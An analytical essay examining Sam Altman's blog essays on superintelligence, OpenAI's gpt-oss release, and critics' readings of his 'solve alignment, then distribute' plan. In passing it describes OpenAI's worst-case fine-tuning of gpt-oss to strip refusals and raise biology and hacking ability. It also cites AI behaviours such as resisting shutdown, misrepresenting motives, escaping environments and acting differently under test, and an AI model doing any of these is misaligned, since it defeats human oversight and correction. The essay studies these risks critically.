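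OpenAI released the model, gpt-oss, in two sizes on 5 August 2025. It was the company's first open language model since GPT-2 (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*), and OpenAI kept its most valuable technology closed. Altman's explanation echoed his essay. According to Gizmodo, he wrote, "We believe in individual empowerment." Sherwood News reported that he told the public he expected "far more good than bad" to come of the release.

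OpenAI could not repair gpt-oss after release, so its researchers tried to find out beforehand how dangerous a capable attacker could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe training the larger version to be as dangerous as they could. They assumed the attacker had strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not build such a model from scratch.

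They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none of them, and found that they could do this without reducing its general ability. They then trained one version on biology with a web browser, and another on hacking challenges. Overall, the altered models still performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" danger level. In biology, the altered model beat o3 by one point on a test of practical know-how but did worse on OpenAI's other tests. It was also worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. On separate tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it roughly matched o3 and scored about three to five points higher than the Chinese open model DeepSeek R1 with web browsing.

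Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might slightly increase the biological capability available from open models. They gave this comparison more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because the company could not meaningfully intervene after release. That is reasonable for a single decision, since publishing something attackers can already download does little extra harm, but it is riskier as a general rule. If each developer adds a little to the last open model, the total danger can grow substantially without any one release looking unacceptable. Wallace and colleagues may have overstated how much this release added, because they did not give the rival models the same dangerous training.

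These tests are much more careful than anything Altman describes in the two essays, and the July delay shows that he was willing to postpone a release for them. OpenAI also asked outsiders to check the method, including METR (2025), a group that evaluates AI models. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and did not assess whether releasing gpt-oss was wise. It made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI said it had adopted nine. By METR's count, OpenAI carried out five of the six most urgent ones.

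OpenAI only partly addressed the sixth, which was to set out clear criteria for rating a model "High". It told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biological and chemical risk in advance, but it did not share them. METR could therefore see gpt-oss's scores but not what score would have rated "High".

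## "The Gentle Singularity": solve alignment, then distribute superintelligence

In "Three Observations", Altman treated safety and user freedom as a trade-off. Four months later, in "The Gentle Singularity", he put them in sequence, with safety first. Near the end of the essay, he wrote, "We do need to solve the safety issues, technically and societally", and said it is then "critically important to widely distribute access to superintelligence". His two-step plan is to solve the alignment problem and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available.

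### The central sentence

In this sentence, Altman justifies access by citing "the economic implications" but doesn't say why safety matters. The "do" in "We do need to" sounds like a concession. "The safety issues" suggests that readers already know which issues he means, but the essay doesn't list them. "Then" probably sets the strictest condition, because it makes distribution wait for safety. Nothing in "Reflections" or "Three Observations" had to wait in this way.

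"Technically" most naturally covers work on the AI systems themselves, which could include training a system to have the right aims, testing whether it has them, keeping the ability to shut it down and preventing thieves from copying it. Altman discusses only the system's aims. "Societally" could cover far more, including liability laws, treaties and incomes for people who lose their jobs. A legislature might pass a liability law in a year, while a treaty could take decades. Readers cannot tell which of these must be finished before distribution begins.

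Altman has used the idea in at least two ways elsewhere. In February 2024, he was concerned with AI's effects on society. He told a summit in Dubai that he worried less about killer robots than about "very subtle societal misalignments", which could do great harm without anyone intending it (Fortune, 2024). Altman's "Our principles", published in April 2026, focuses more on society's defences. It calls for countermeasures that work against any pathogen, and for using AI to secure open-source software and critical infrastructure. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that oversees the company, makes a similar division in its funding plans, separating defences against biological and cyber attacks from "AI model safety", which concerns "the behavior of the systems themselves".

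The difference affects whether anyone could meet the condition. A government can check its defences before a system spreads, for instance by counting its protective equipment. Subtle effects on society mostly appear once many people use the system, so nobody could fully solve them beforehand.

The numbered plan makes alignment step 1 but gives the societal half no step of its own. Society's main task appears only within step 2, where Altman says that society must decide on "broad bounds" for users and that the conversation should start soon. The sentence puts societal work before wide access, while the plan puts much of it alongside wide access. Altman introduces the plan with "might be something like", so it would be unfair to hold him to every detail, but the plan consists mostly of the order of its steps.

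### What step 1 demands

The guarantee in step 1 concerns "what we collectively really want over the long-term", so obeying a user is not enough. Suppose a man with a gambling habit tells an AI agent to place a large bet. An obedient agent would place it, but an agent that served what he really wanted over the long term might refuse, and one that served everyone's wishes might also consider his children. "Really", "long-term" and "collectively" each give the system a possible reason to overrule its user.

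Even a developer who knew everyone's wishes would still have to combine them. Imagine three equally large groups voting on AI companions for teenagers:

- One group prefers a ban, then limited use, then free use.
- Another prefers limited use, then free use, then a ban.
- The third prefers free use, then a ban, and likes limited use least because it thinks the limits would be unenforceable.

Two of the three groups prefer a ban to limited use, two prefer limited use to free use, and two prefer free use to a ban. Whichever rule wins, a majority prefers another. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in the eighteenth century. Other voting methods would produce a winner, but someone has to choose the method, and that choice can decide the result.

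OpenAI tried a small version of the exercise eleven weeks after the essay. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how the company recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries and asked them to rank four possible answers to each of several contentious requests. An AI model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave. The people and the model agreed about 80% of the time. Their disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

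That level of agreement is encouraging, but the disagreements were on subjects that people already argue about. Participants also judged the answers without weighing one principle against another, so the survey probably measured first reactions better than considered, long-term wishes. OpenAI acknowledged this limit and accepted that no single default would satisfy everyone on some questions. It also kept the final decision, adopting some of the resulting proposals, postponing others and setting others aside "based on principle or feasibility".

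Someone would then have to certify the guarantee, and Altman doesn't say who. Testing alone could hardly provide such a guarantee. If a developer tests a model in a million conversations and finds no failures, it can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below three in a million (roughly three divided by the number of tests). If 500 million users each had one conversation a week, that rate would still allow up to 1,500 failures a week. Altman makes a similar point earlier in the essay, warning about "a small misalignment multiplied by hundreds of millions of people". The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use, which might not be true if it could recognise a test.

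Some researchers set a lower bar for solving alignment. In the first essay of his series "How do we solve the alignment problem?", the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers the problem solved once developers have built superintelligent agents and can safely get the main benefits from them, without people having lost control. He distinguishes this from "complete alignment", in which the systems fully share the values people would endorse after unlimited reflection. Altman's phrase "really want" sounds closer to complete alignment, though he may not have meant anything so exact.

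Carlsmith doubts that people need complete alignment. The classic argument for it assumes that nobody could correct or shut down a superintelligence, so its goals would have to be exactly right from the start, but he thinks developers should not give up on correction. In step 1, Altman says what AI systems should aim at, but not whether people could stop one that aimed at something else. A plan that allowed for imperfect values but included a reliable way to stop the system would be easier to check, and arguably safer.

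### The social media example

Altman's only example of misaligned AI is the algorithm behind a social media feed. He writes that these algorithms are "incredible at getting you to keep scrolling" and clearly understand people's short-term preferences, but exploit something in the brain that overrides long-term ones. The example works well for a general audience because most readers have felt the effect. It also shows that a system can understand people very well and still work against them, a problem that greater intelligence would not fix by itself.

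But a feed generally does what its owner wants. Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, calls feeds "clearly aligned to the companies in question" and adds that everyone knows how to make them serve users far better, and why companies don't. If so, the obstacle is largely commercial, and the feed is an example of a problem to be solved "societally", although Altman uses it to explain the technical step. A company could solve every technical problem in alignment and still choose to sell a system that harmed its users. Mowshowitz also notes that even a feed that served each user's true preferences might conflict with what people collectively want, for instance if it were so good that they used it too much.

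The example also leaves out loss of control. Carlsmith's list of "rogue" behaviours includes resisting shutdown, misrepresenting motives, escaping from an operating environment and seeking unauthorised resources. None of these is a realistic worry about a feed, and engineers can change its ranking rules in an afternoon. Someone who knew misalignment only from Altman's example would picture a harmful product that its owner could fix but hadn't.

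Mowshowitz reproduces an exchange between two people who work on AI risk. Eli Lifland, a forecaster, worried most that developers would be unable to align superintelligence with any goal, and thought Altman's example gave the wrong impression. Jeffrey Ladish replied that the target seemed right, because anyone who could give a system a long-term goal would already have solved part of that problem, though he still thought Altman "wildly optimistic". Ladish is right about the definition, since a developer who met Altman's standard would also have avoided the failure Lifland fears, but Lifland's point about the example still holds.

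### A guarantee followed by trial and error

Altman is much more relaxed about step 2. He calls society "resilient, creative", expects "plenty of mistakes", accepts that "some things will go really wrong", and trusts people to learn. This seems hard to reconcile with step 1. If developers have robustly guaranteed that AI systems pursue what people really want, it is unclear why things would go really wrong straight afterwards. It is also not obvious why anyone needs a guarantee first if society learns so well from mistakes.

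The steps fit together if the guarantee covers the system's aims and people learn by trial and error how to use the system. Aviation works roughly this way, since regulators certify an aircraft before it carries passengers and airlines then learn from experience which routes and fares make sense. People might be sure that superintelligence would not turn against them and still make mistakes about taxes, schools or how much work to give to machines. Such mistakes could be painful, but people could usually reverse them. Altman probably means this, since this reading keeps both steps useful.

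Deliberate misuse is harder to fit into Altman's plan. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the fundamental danger is the power superintelligence would confer, together with lower barriers to making dangerous technologies. A system that never went rogue could still help a malicious user cause a disaster that society could not recover or learn from. Altman could reply that people collectively don't want a new plague, so a system aligned in his sense would refuse to help make one. That is a good answer, but it means the system must sometimes put the collective's wishes above the user's.

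Altman wants users to have a lot of freedom "within broad bounds society has to decide on". Most legal systems similarly allow freedom within limits. But a developer cannot guarantee that a system will respect the bounds until someone has set them, so at least the most important ones should be set in step 1, solving alignment.

Until society decides, companies set the bounds themselves. In an explanation of its Model Spec, OpenAI calls the rules "an evolving document" and says it revises them as it learns from deployment and feedback. This is partly trial and error, which has the same limits as gradual release. It works better for rules on how a chatbot should discuss politics than for rules on dangerous viruses.

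### Alignment before distribution, or before building?

Superintelligence has to be built before it can be distributed widely. Alignment could be solved before both steps, between them, or after both.

| Order | What happens | Compatible with Altman's plan? |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, D | Developers solve alignment, build superintelligence and then distribute it | Yes |
| B, A, D | Developers build superintelligence, keep it in-house until they have solved alignment, and then distribute it | Yes |
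| B, D, A | Developers build and distribute superintelligence before they have solved alignment | No |

Altman puts solving alignment before distributing superintelligence, but does not say whether alignment must be solved before superintelligence is built. He may have thought this too obvious to mention. But he begins the essay by saying that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity is close to building superintelligence, while alignment is still a problem to solve.

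Altman also describes how AI could bring superintelligence closer through recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps build still better AI. He thinks its use in speeding up AI research may be the most significant thing about advanced AI. Researchers already use AI tools to find new ideas and create better systems, which he calls "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" and distinguishes from a system rewriting its own code with complete autonomy.

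Faster research could produce superintelligence before alignment is solved. Suppose that, at the old pace, alignment would take ten more years and superintelligence twelve, but AI speeds up work on superintelligence fivefold and alignment research only threefold, because people have to check more of the alignment research themselves. Superintelligence would then arrive after about two years and five months, and a solution to alignment after three years and four months. For about eleven months, a developer would have a superintelligence that it did not know how to align. These numbers are invented. AI might instead speed up alignment research more, and Altman doesn't say which he expects.

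If A came late, the plan would prevent wide distribution in the meantime but not internal use, so a system with unreliable aims might help design its successor. Suppose each generation has a 95% chance of passing sound aims on to the next. The chance that the aims are still sound after ten generations is 0.95^10, or about 60%. Careful checks between generations would improve those odds, but rapid research would leave less time for checking.

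There is a reasonable case for using AI to help with alignment. Carlsmith regards safe help in designing the next generation of systems as one of the most valuable things advanced AI could provide, and he sees particular hope in systems that fall short of superintelligence. A developer could keep to Altman's order, alignment first and distribution second, by using these weaker systems to solve alignment before building anything stronger. A developer who waited for superintelligence to solve alignment would have to rely on it before anyone knew it was safe.

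The developer might also lose the choice of when to distribute superintelligence, because thieves could copy the system or a less cautious competitor could release its own. Carlsmith warns that one developer might solve alignment too late to prevent a loss of control, because a rogue system was already at large or more reckless developers held most of the power. If a superintelligence escaped human control during the gap, people might never be able to complete step 1.

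Altman's claim that progress is "one smooth curve" and that the singularity "happens bit by bit" raises a different difficulty. If he is right, no single model will obviously be the first superintelligence, so developers will have no clear deadline for solving alignment. He already calls ChatGPT, "in some big sense", more powerful than any human who has ever lived, and he says the economic value of AI is driving the construction of infrastructure for still more powerful systems. A company could release one model after another without breaking the plan, as long as it judged each time that superintelligence had not quite arrived.

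OpenAI had still not completed the first step, solving alignment, in 2026. Altman told Heath that year that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", in a report that Mowshowitz quotes. Constantin reported that in November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed that developers show they have enough safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

Altman was franker on a podcast released on 6 December, where he said his confidence that full recursive self-improvement would go well for people was "not super-high" (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*). He wanted limits on how fast and how far it could go, and thought these limits mattered more than letting everyone use new models before laboratories use them for automated research. In the essay, he had described the early stages of recursive self-improvement without attaching any safety condition.

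### Mowshowitz's criticisms and Pethokoukis's reading

Mowshowitz thanks Altman for publishing the essay, which he found helpful, but disputes most of it. He summarises the plan as solving alignment, making superintelligence cheap and widespread, and muddling through the rest. He calls the plan "contradictory" and says it "isn't an answer".

He sees a contradiction between user freedom and collective wishes. If every AI agent acts towards what humanity collectively wants, he asks, how can individual users direct their own agents freely, and who decides when a user's wishes conflict with the collective's? Altman's broad bounds are a reasonable answer to the question about freedom, but they don't settle who decides, because "society" is not an institution that can make formal decisions.

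Mowshowitz accuses Altman of shifting responsibility to society by telling it "you first", and of being content to put off dealing with the effects of the singularity until after it has happened. This is a little harsh, since Altman says that the sooner the discussion begins, the better, and OpenAI published its survey that August. But Altman proposes no bounds of his own. Legislation is one of the main ways a society could set such bounds, and Platformer noted in April 2026 that OpenAI had repeatedly fought legislatures' attempts to regulate AI.

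Mowshowitz also doubts that society would be as resilient as Altman expects. He compares some changes to decapitation, which nobody adapts to, and asks what "society" means once the most capable agents are machines. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, by James Pethokoukis in his pro-growth newsletter Faster, Please!, is more hopeful. It is sympathetic to the "gentle" thesis because important technologies have often taken a long time to move from the laboratory to the market and raise productivity. If AI follows that pattern, people will have time to adjust.

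Mowshowitz anticipates this kind of argument from history. He says earlier technologies were tools that left people as the most capable agents, which superintelligence would not do. As a warning, he cites chess, where people working with programs could for a time beat programs playing alone, but eventually the people added nothing.

Slow adoption would help with D but do little about B. A company may take ten years to reorganise its offices around AI, while a laboratory can use a new model for research the day it finishes training. Pethokoukis's history is therefore more reassuring about jobs than about a late solution to alignment. He also doubted that superintelligence was as close as Altman suggested, because he saw no sign of it in economic data, business adoption or financial markets. If he was right, developers would have had more time to solve alignment, but his evidence dates from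 June 2025. By December 2026, Sanders reports, Altman was pointing to start-ups in which two or three founders run a huge fleet of AI agents, which he said had been impossible at that scale a year earlier.

Mowshowitz asks why anyone who controlled superintelligence would share that power voluntarily. He also asks how Altman's wish to keep superintelligence from being too concentrated in any one country fits with talk of America winning the AI race. Altman's economic argument supports wide access but doesn't show why powerful people would allow it. OpenAI has a commercial reason to sell access to as many people as possible, but much less reason to give up control of the system itself.

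Mowshowitz's simplest complaint is that Altman doesn't say how to solve alignment, or how a solution would survive wide distribution. Pethokoukis doesn't discuss alignment or the two steps, but his account of the essay's purpose suggests the defence that a technical research plan would have been out of place in an essay meant to calm people worried about their jobs. He calls it "a serious piece meant to inform and also persuade", and sees it as a response to public anxiety. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had recently predicted 20% unemployment, and a Pew survey had found that only 17% of Americans viewed AI positively, against 56% of experts.

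Mowshowitz accepts that these questions were not "the point" of the essay, but argues that the singularity can stay gentle only if someone has the right answers to them. This is a strong reply, because Altman's reassurance depends on step 1 succeeding. Pethokoukis and Mowshowitz notice much the same persuasive technique in the essay, though it bothers Mowshowitz more. Pethokoukis observes that if superintelligence feels inevitable rather than threatening, "resistance dissolves". Mowshowitz reads Altman's closing wish for an uneventful passage through superintelligence as "don't regulate me".

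Altman deserves some credit that Mowshowitz doesn't give him. In "The Intelligence Age" he left the dangers unnamed, and in the next two essays he mainly discussed gradual release and trade-offs with user freedom. In "The Gentle Singularity" he names the alignment problem, defines it and puts solving it before the wide distribution his company hopes to provide. Critics can compare OpenAI's systems with that definition, which they couldn't do with a phrase like "extremely high-stakes challenges". The blogger Alberto Romero liked the essay's mix of optimism and caution in The Algorithmic Bridge's *'The Gentle Singularity' If Sam Altman Were Candid*, though he added, "At least on the surface."

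Still, as a reader commented below Mowshowitz's post, Altman never suggests that solving alignment might be hard. He also does not say what developers should do if they cannot solve it. Carlsmith uses the term "costly non-failure" for an outcome in which people stay safe but miss out on the main benefits of superintelligence, and he thinks people should accept it if necessary. Altman's two steps do not account for that outcome.

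## How much of each essay is about risk

In "The Gentle Singularity", Altman says the alignment problem should be solved before superintelligence is widely distributed, and he describes that step in 71 of the essay's 1,742 words. Critics have often complained that he treats the dangers of AI too briefly. Losey, for example, wrote that "The Intelligence Age" "only briefly touches on" them. Counting words is a crude way to check such complaints, but it lets us compare the four essays.

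### The counting rule

Only the body text counts, so titles and footnotes are left out. There are two counts:

- The narrow count covers passages in which Altman uses any form of the words "safe" or "align", such as "safer" or "misalignment". An explanation or example attached to such a passage counts with it.
- The wide count adds every other passage in which he mentions a harm or serious difficulty that AI might bring, or calls for care in dealing with it.

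If only part of a sentence is about risk, only that part counts, without the "and" or "but" that joins it to the rest. The sentence about solving the safety issues "technically and societally" therefore contributes 11 words, because the rest of it is about distributing access.

One sentence in "The Gentle Singularity" is a borderline case. Altman writes that the sooner the world starts discussing the bounds on users and "how we define collective alignment", the better. This is part of his second step, distribution, and is arguably more about politics than safety. The narrow count includes all 22 words because the sentence mentions alignment. Without them, the essay's narrow count would fall from 122 words to 100, or from 7.0% of the text to 5.7%.

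A rule based on particular words also misses passages that make a similar point differently. For example, it excludes the 20-word remark in "Three Observations" about giving society and the technology time to "co-evolve", because the remark doesn't mention safety. Altman had tied the same idea to safety in "Reflections". Including the remark would raise the narrow share of "Three Observations" from 5.0% to 6.7%.

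### The four essays compared

| Essay | Words | Narrow count | Wide count |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The Intelligence Age" | 1,100 | 0 (0%) | 137 (12.5%) |
| "Reflections" | 1,571 | 103 (6.6%) | 120 (7.6%) |
| "Three Observations" | 1,233 | 62 (5.0%) | 127 (10.3%) |
| "The Gentle Singularity" | 1,742 | 122 (7.0%) | 168 (9.6%) |
| All four | 5,646 | 287 (5.1%) | 552 (9.8%) |

About one word in twenty across the four essays is about safety or alignment, and about one in ten is about harm or safety of any kind. At 240 words a minute, reading all four takes under 24 minutes, of which a little over one minute is on safety and alignment.

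"The Intelligence Age" has the lowest narrow share and the highest wide share. Altman never uses the words "safety" or "alignment" in it, but he devotes 60 words to the main risk passage, 27 to wars and scarcity, 27 to downsides in general and 23 to the labour market. Counting sentences gives a similar result, with six of the 44 mentioning some harm, difficulty or need for care. Losey's "briefly" fairly describes how Altman treats each danger, but problems take up a larger share of this essay than of the three that followed.

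The wide count depends on where counting stops in the labour sentence. After 23 words about the job market, Altman adds 35 words of reassurance, which the rule leaves out. Including them would raise the wide count to 172 words, or 15.6%, although they are meant to make the risk seem smaller.

"Reflections" is almost the reverse. Nearly all its safety words are in one 95-word paragraph about gradual release and OpenAI's research. The other eight come from a remark that the company hoped its ChatGPT demo would help make its models "better and safer". The wide count adds only a 17-word call to act "with great care". The essay explains how OpenAI intends to make AI safe, but none of these passages names anything that AI might do wrong.

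In "Three Observations", Altman writes 37 words on the trade-off between safety and user freedom and 25 on AGI safety limits. The dangers he describes are mostly political and economic. He writes 25 words on surveillance by authoritarian governments, 15 on inequality and 25 on the balance of power between capital and labour.

"The Gentle Singularity" has the highest narrow share. Without the borderline sentence, it still has the highest if "Reflections" is excluded. The social media example takes 43 words, more than a third of the essay's narrow count, and without it the narrow share would be 4.5%. The definition of alignment takes 28 words, the condition itself takes 11, and the warning about a small misalignment affecting hundreds of millions of people takes 18. The wide count adds 46 words from brief mentions of lost jobs, "serious challenges", concentrated control of superintelligence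 and things going "really wrong".

The type of essay affects these shares too. About half of "Reflections" is about OpenAI and Altman's dismissal, where readers wouldn't expect much about AI risk. The safety paragraph makes up roughly 12% of the other half.

### What else gets room

In "The Gentle Singularity," Altman uses 28 words to define alignment. He uses 56 to describe the energy and water that a ChatGPT query uses, 47 to discuss the "idea guys" whom technical people in start-ups used to mock, and an 81-word paragraph to describe what people may have discovered by 2035.

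The footnote about Microsoft in "Three Observations" is 71 words long, more than the essay's two safety passages combined and nearly three times the 25 words on safety limits. In "Reflections", four paragraphs on Altman's dismissal and its lessons take about 220 words. A footnote thanking his friends Ron Conway, an investor, and Brian Chesky, Airbnb's chief executive, for helping him through the dismissal takes 364 words, about three and a half times the narrow count for the body of the essay.

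Some of these comparisons are a little unfair. A chief executive has good reason to be careful about a contract with a major partner, and it is reasonable to thank people at length in a personal essay. In the energy passage, Altman answers a question he says people often ask. The passage could belong in the wide count, because many people worry about AI's harm to the environment. He presents the figures as a matter of curiosity, so the rule excludes them, but including them would raise the essay's wide share to 12.9%.

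Altman had room to be more specific about risk, since a personal blog has no word limit. He uses 12 words to compare a query's energy use to running an oven for just over a second, and in the same space he could have named a few of "the safety issues" that he says people need to solve.

### Short passages and strong conditions

Altman's 11-word condition could matter more than its length suggests, because his plan for distributing superintelligence comes after it. Similarly, a 50-page contract for the sale of a house may include one line making the sale depend on a satisfactory survey. If the survey finds serious structural problems, the other pages no longer matter much.

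An author who writes little about a danger may still believe in it, because he may consider it obvious or have discussed it elsewhere. The public statement on extinction risk that Altman signed in 2023 was one 22-word sentence, blunter than anything in these four essays. A long discussion can also mislead, since a company could fill several pages with safety language without committing itself to anything.

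An essay's purpose also affects how much of it is about risk. If Altman wrote "The Gentle Singularity" to calm public worry, as *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* suggests, he would probably have written little about the dangers, however serious he thought they were.

Word counts are better evidence of what an author chose to develop than of how strong a condition is. Altman defines his condition and gives an example, but he doesn't say who would check whether it has been met, by what date, or what would happen if it hadn't. These omissions weaken the condition more than its brevity does.

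### "Abundant Intelligence" and the Sora posts

*Abundant Intelligence*, published on 23 September 2025, a year to the day after *The Intelligence Age*, proposed a factory that could produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Altman wrote that with ten gigawatts, AI might work out how to cure cancer or how to tutor every student on earth. He concluded "let's go build" because a shortage of computing power would force people to choose between the two, and nobody wants to make that choice.

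The post is 358 words long and contains no safety condition. Both counts are zero. The only bad outcome Altman considers is missing out on benefits because there is too little AI. In "The Intelligence Age", he had at least warned that scarcity could lead to war.

The omission is more noticeable because the post covers both building AI and distributing it. Altman wants computing power to run existing models and to train new ones, "to keep making them better and better". He also suggests that access to AI may eventually count as a fundamental human right. In June he had put safety before wide access to superintelligence, but in September he argued for more capable models and more access without mentioning that order. A short post about construction plans is weak evidence that he had changed his mind, but it does show that he didn't always repeat the condition when he called for expansion.

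A week later, on 30 September, he introduced Sora, an app for making and sharing AI-generated videos, in a post shorter than any of the four essays. Three paragraphs of it deal with the app's possible harms and OpenAI's precautions. They total about 180 words, more than the wide count for any of the essays on superintelligence. He mentions addiction, bullying, deepfakes and a feed of worthless videos that people cannot stop watching.

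Altman also set a condition for Sora that is much more specific than anything in those essays. Most users, looking back over six months, should feel that Sora had made their lives better. If they didn't, OpenAI would make significant changes, and if it couldn't fix the problem, it would "discontinue offering the service".

Within four days of the launch, Altman (2025) announced in *Sora update #1* that rights holders would get more control over how people used their characters. He wrote that OpenAI had discussed the matter before launch, but that it could "do more than just theorize" now that people were using the product.

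The Sora posts make it hard to attribute the four essays' brevity about risk to Altman's writing style. The difference may be that a video app's harms are familiar and the company already had some remedies to describe, whereas superintelligence doesn't exist yet, so its dangers are harder to detail. But if superintelligence is as powerful as Altman expects, a safety condition with a test and a consequence for failing it would be more useful for superintelligence than for a video app.

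### Pérez-Urbina's study of 14 texts

These counts don't show whether Altman writes unusually little about risk for someone in his position. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) compares him with six other AI executives and investors, using two texts by each person published between 2017 and 2025. Altman's two are "The Intelligence Age" and his July 2024 Washington Post article on who will control AI.

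Pérez-Urbina uses "doctrine" in the title to mean excessive trust in technology as the best way to solve complicated social problems. He labelled individual sentences with codes. Some codes mark beliefs, for example that technology will create a near-perfect future or is the main driver of progress. Others mark responses to a concern about AI, such as acknowledging a risk, dismissing it, or proposing a technical or non-technical solution.

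Each code has a weight of one or two. Pérez-Urbina counted how often each code appeared per 1,000 words, multiplied by the weight, and added up the results on each side. If P is the total for the doctrine and A the total against it, his two scores are:

- Adherence = P − A
- Balance = the smaller of P and A, divided by P + A

A positive adherence score means the text leans towards the doctrine. Balance runs from 0, for a completely one-sided text, to 0.5, for one with equal totals on the two sides.

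His worked example is a text of 2,000 words. Six sentences describe technology as the driver of progress, which has a weight of two, and four put too much emphasis on efficiency, which has a weight of one. Per 1,000 words, that gives 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8 points. He supposes that responses to concerns add 2 more points for the doctrine, so P is 10. He also supposes that A is 5, so adherence is 5 and balance is 5/15, or about 0.33. The text therefore favours the doctrine but includes a fair amount of the opposing view.

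"The Intelligence Age" had one of the four highest adherence scores, along with texts by the investors Marc Andreessen and Vinod Khosla and by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. It was also one-sided, while Altman's article from two months earlier leaned the same way only moderately. Pérez-Urbina warns against reading such a difference as a change of belief, because an author may write differently for another audience or occasion.

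This result fits the word count better than it first appears to. One word in eight of "The Intelligence Age" is about some harm or difficulty, but Pérez-Urbina also scored how the author handled concerns after raising them, as well as the promises in the rest of the text. An essay can mention many problems and still get a high adherence score if the author quickly plays them down.

### What the scores depend on

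Pérez-Urbina chose the weights himself, giving two points to the beliefs and responses he considered most central or forceful. He explains his reasons and describes the scores as a guide to closer reading, not an objective measure of anyone's beliefs. The choice of weights greatly affects the scores. If the progress sentences in his worked example had a weight of one and everything else stayed the same, adherence would fall from 5 to 2 and balance would rise to about 0.42.

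A single decision about a sentence also affects the total more in a short essay. One more sentence with a weight of two changes the total by about 1.8 points in an essay of 1,100 words, but by only 0.2 in an essay of 10,000. A reader who disagreed with Pérez-Urbina about three or four sentences in "The Intelligence Age" could get a noticeably different total.

The scoring of technical solutions is a bigger problem for anyone interested in AI safety. Acknowledging a risk counts as one point against the doctrine, but then proposing a technical solution counts as two points for it, so an author who does both scores one point higher on adherence than one who says nothing. This makes some sense for a problem like unequal schooling, where a new app may distract from the real causes, but less for alignment, which is at least partly a technical problem. "The Gentle Singularity" appeared after Pérez-Urbina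 collected his texts in March 2025, but under his rules Altman's call to solve alignment could well have counted towards excessive faith in technology.

His most relevant finding is that in 13 of the 14 texts, the author admitted a risk and then, at least once, managed, justified or resolved the concern in technology's favour. The remaining text, Andreessen's "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", acknowledges no concerns. Barkett found much the same pattern in his comparison of Altman and Amodei.

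A pattern that appears in all 13 texts cannot separate careful authors from careless ones. Pérez-Urbina scored one of the 13, Amodei's 2023 speech on Anthropic's policy for handling dangerous models, as strongly opposed to the doctrine. Most people who raise a problem in public also say what they would do about it, and it would be odd to criticise them for that without considering whether their response is adequate to the risk.

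The study includes only two of Altman's texts, both from the same summer and autumn, which is little basis for describing how he writes about risk. It leaves out "Reflections" and "Three Observations", although both had appeared by March 2025. Pérez-Urbina also openly describes his paper as written against the doctrine.

His close reading of "The Intelligence Age" also has a small problem. He quotes Altman as promising shared prosperity "to an unimaginable degree today" and comments on the contrast between "today" and "the future". In the passage as Losey reproduces it, Altman promises prosperity "to a degree that seems unimaginable today". The word "today" describes what people can imagine, not when the prosperity arrives, so the contrast largely disappears.

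The broader criticism of the essay still holds despite this error. One of Pérez-Urbina's codes covers authors who accept that a concern may be real but argue that the benefits outweigh it. Altman's main passage on risk fits that description closely, and in its 60 words he proposes no solution, technical or otherwise.

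## Which problems the essays treat as settled

A settled claim is a sentence that presents a problem as one people have already dealt with or certainly will. Altman may write little about a danger because he sees it this way. The table lists the main settled claims in the four essays, the problems Altman leaves open, and several he doesn't mention.

| Group | Claim or problem | Essay |
|---|---|---|
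| Solved | "we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it" | "Reflections" |
| Solved | "The least-likely part of the work is behind us" | "The Gentle Singularity" |
| Solved | "Society is resilient, creative, and adapts quickly" | "The Gentle Singularity" |
| Certain to be solved | "we will solve the remaining problems" | "The Intelligence Age" |
| Certain to be solved | Technically, "the road in front of us looks fairly clear" | "Three Observations" |
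| Certain to be solved | "most of the path in front of us is now lit" | "The Gentle Singularity" |
| Certain to be solved | "we will figure out new things to do" | "The Gentle Singularity" |
| Open | "Solve the alignment problem" | "The Gentle Singularity" |
| Open | The "broad bounds society has to decide on" | "The Gentle Singularity" |
| Open | The balance between capital and labour, which "could easily get messed up" | "Three Observations" |
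| Open | Wide distribution, since equality "does not seem technologically determined" | "Three Observations" |
| Not mentioned | People losing control of an AI system | None |
| Not mentioned | The use of AI to make weapons | None |
| Not mentioned | Competition between developers as a danger | None |
| Not mentioned | Who judges whether alignment is solved | None |
| Not mentioned | What happens if it is not | None |

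Altman's claims about the road and the path are borderline cases, because he hedges them with "fairly" and "most of". He also qualifies the claim about new things to do with "If history is any guide".

### Capability or safety?

Altman writes, "Deep learning works, and we will solve the remaining problems," in a passage about how AI improves. Deep learning is the method behind current AI, in which a program learns from examples by adjusting a vast number of internal values. Just before this, Altman says that deep learning gets better as developers use more data and computing power, and he goes on to predict that this will continue. In that context, "the remaining problems" most naturally means whatever stops AI from becoming more capable. Axios read the sentence that way and contrasted it with the view of experts who thought OpenAI would need other kinds of machine learning.

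But Altman doesn't limit the phrase to capability. In the sentence before, he calls it a mistake to get distracted by "any particular challenge", and he later uses the same word for AI's "extremely high-stakes challenges". A reader could reasonably conclude that he expects to solve those too. Some faults also make AI both less useful and less safe. Axios, for example, complained that it "behaves unpredictably".

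The claim in "Reflections" that OpenAI knows how to build AGI is clearer. It is about capability, and Altman writes in the same essay that OpenAI will keep advancing its thinking on safety, so he evidently didn't consider that work finished. In December 2025 he wrote in OpenAI's "Ten years" that the company had "a shot to succeed at our mission", which is to make AGI benefit everyone. That is much less confident, but the two statements are compatible, because OpenAI can be sure that it can build AGI without being sure that AGI will turn out well.

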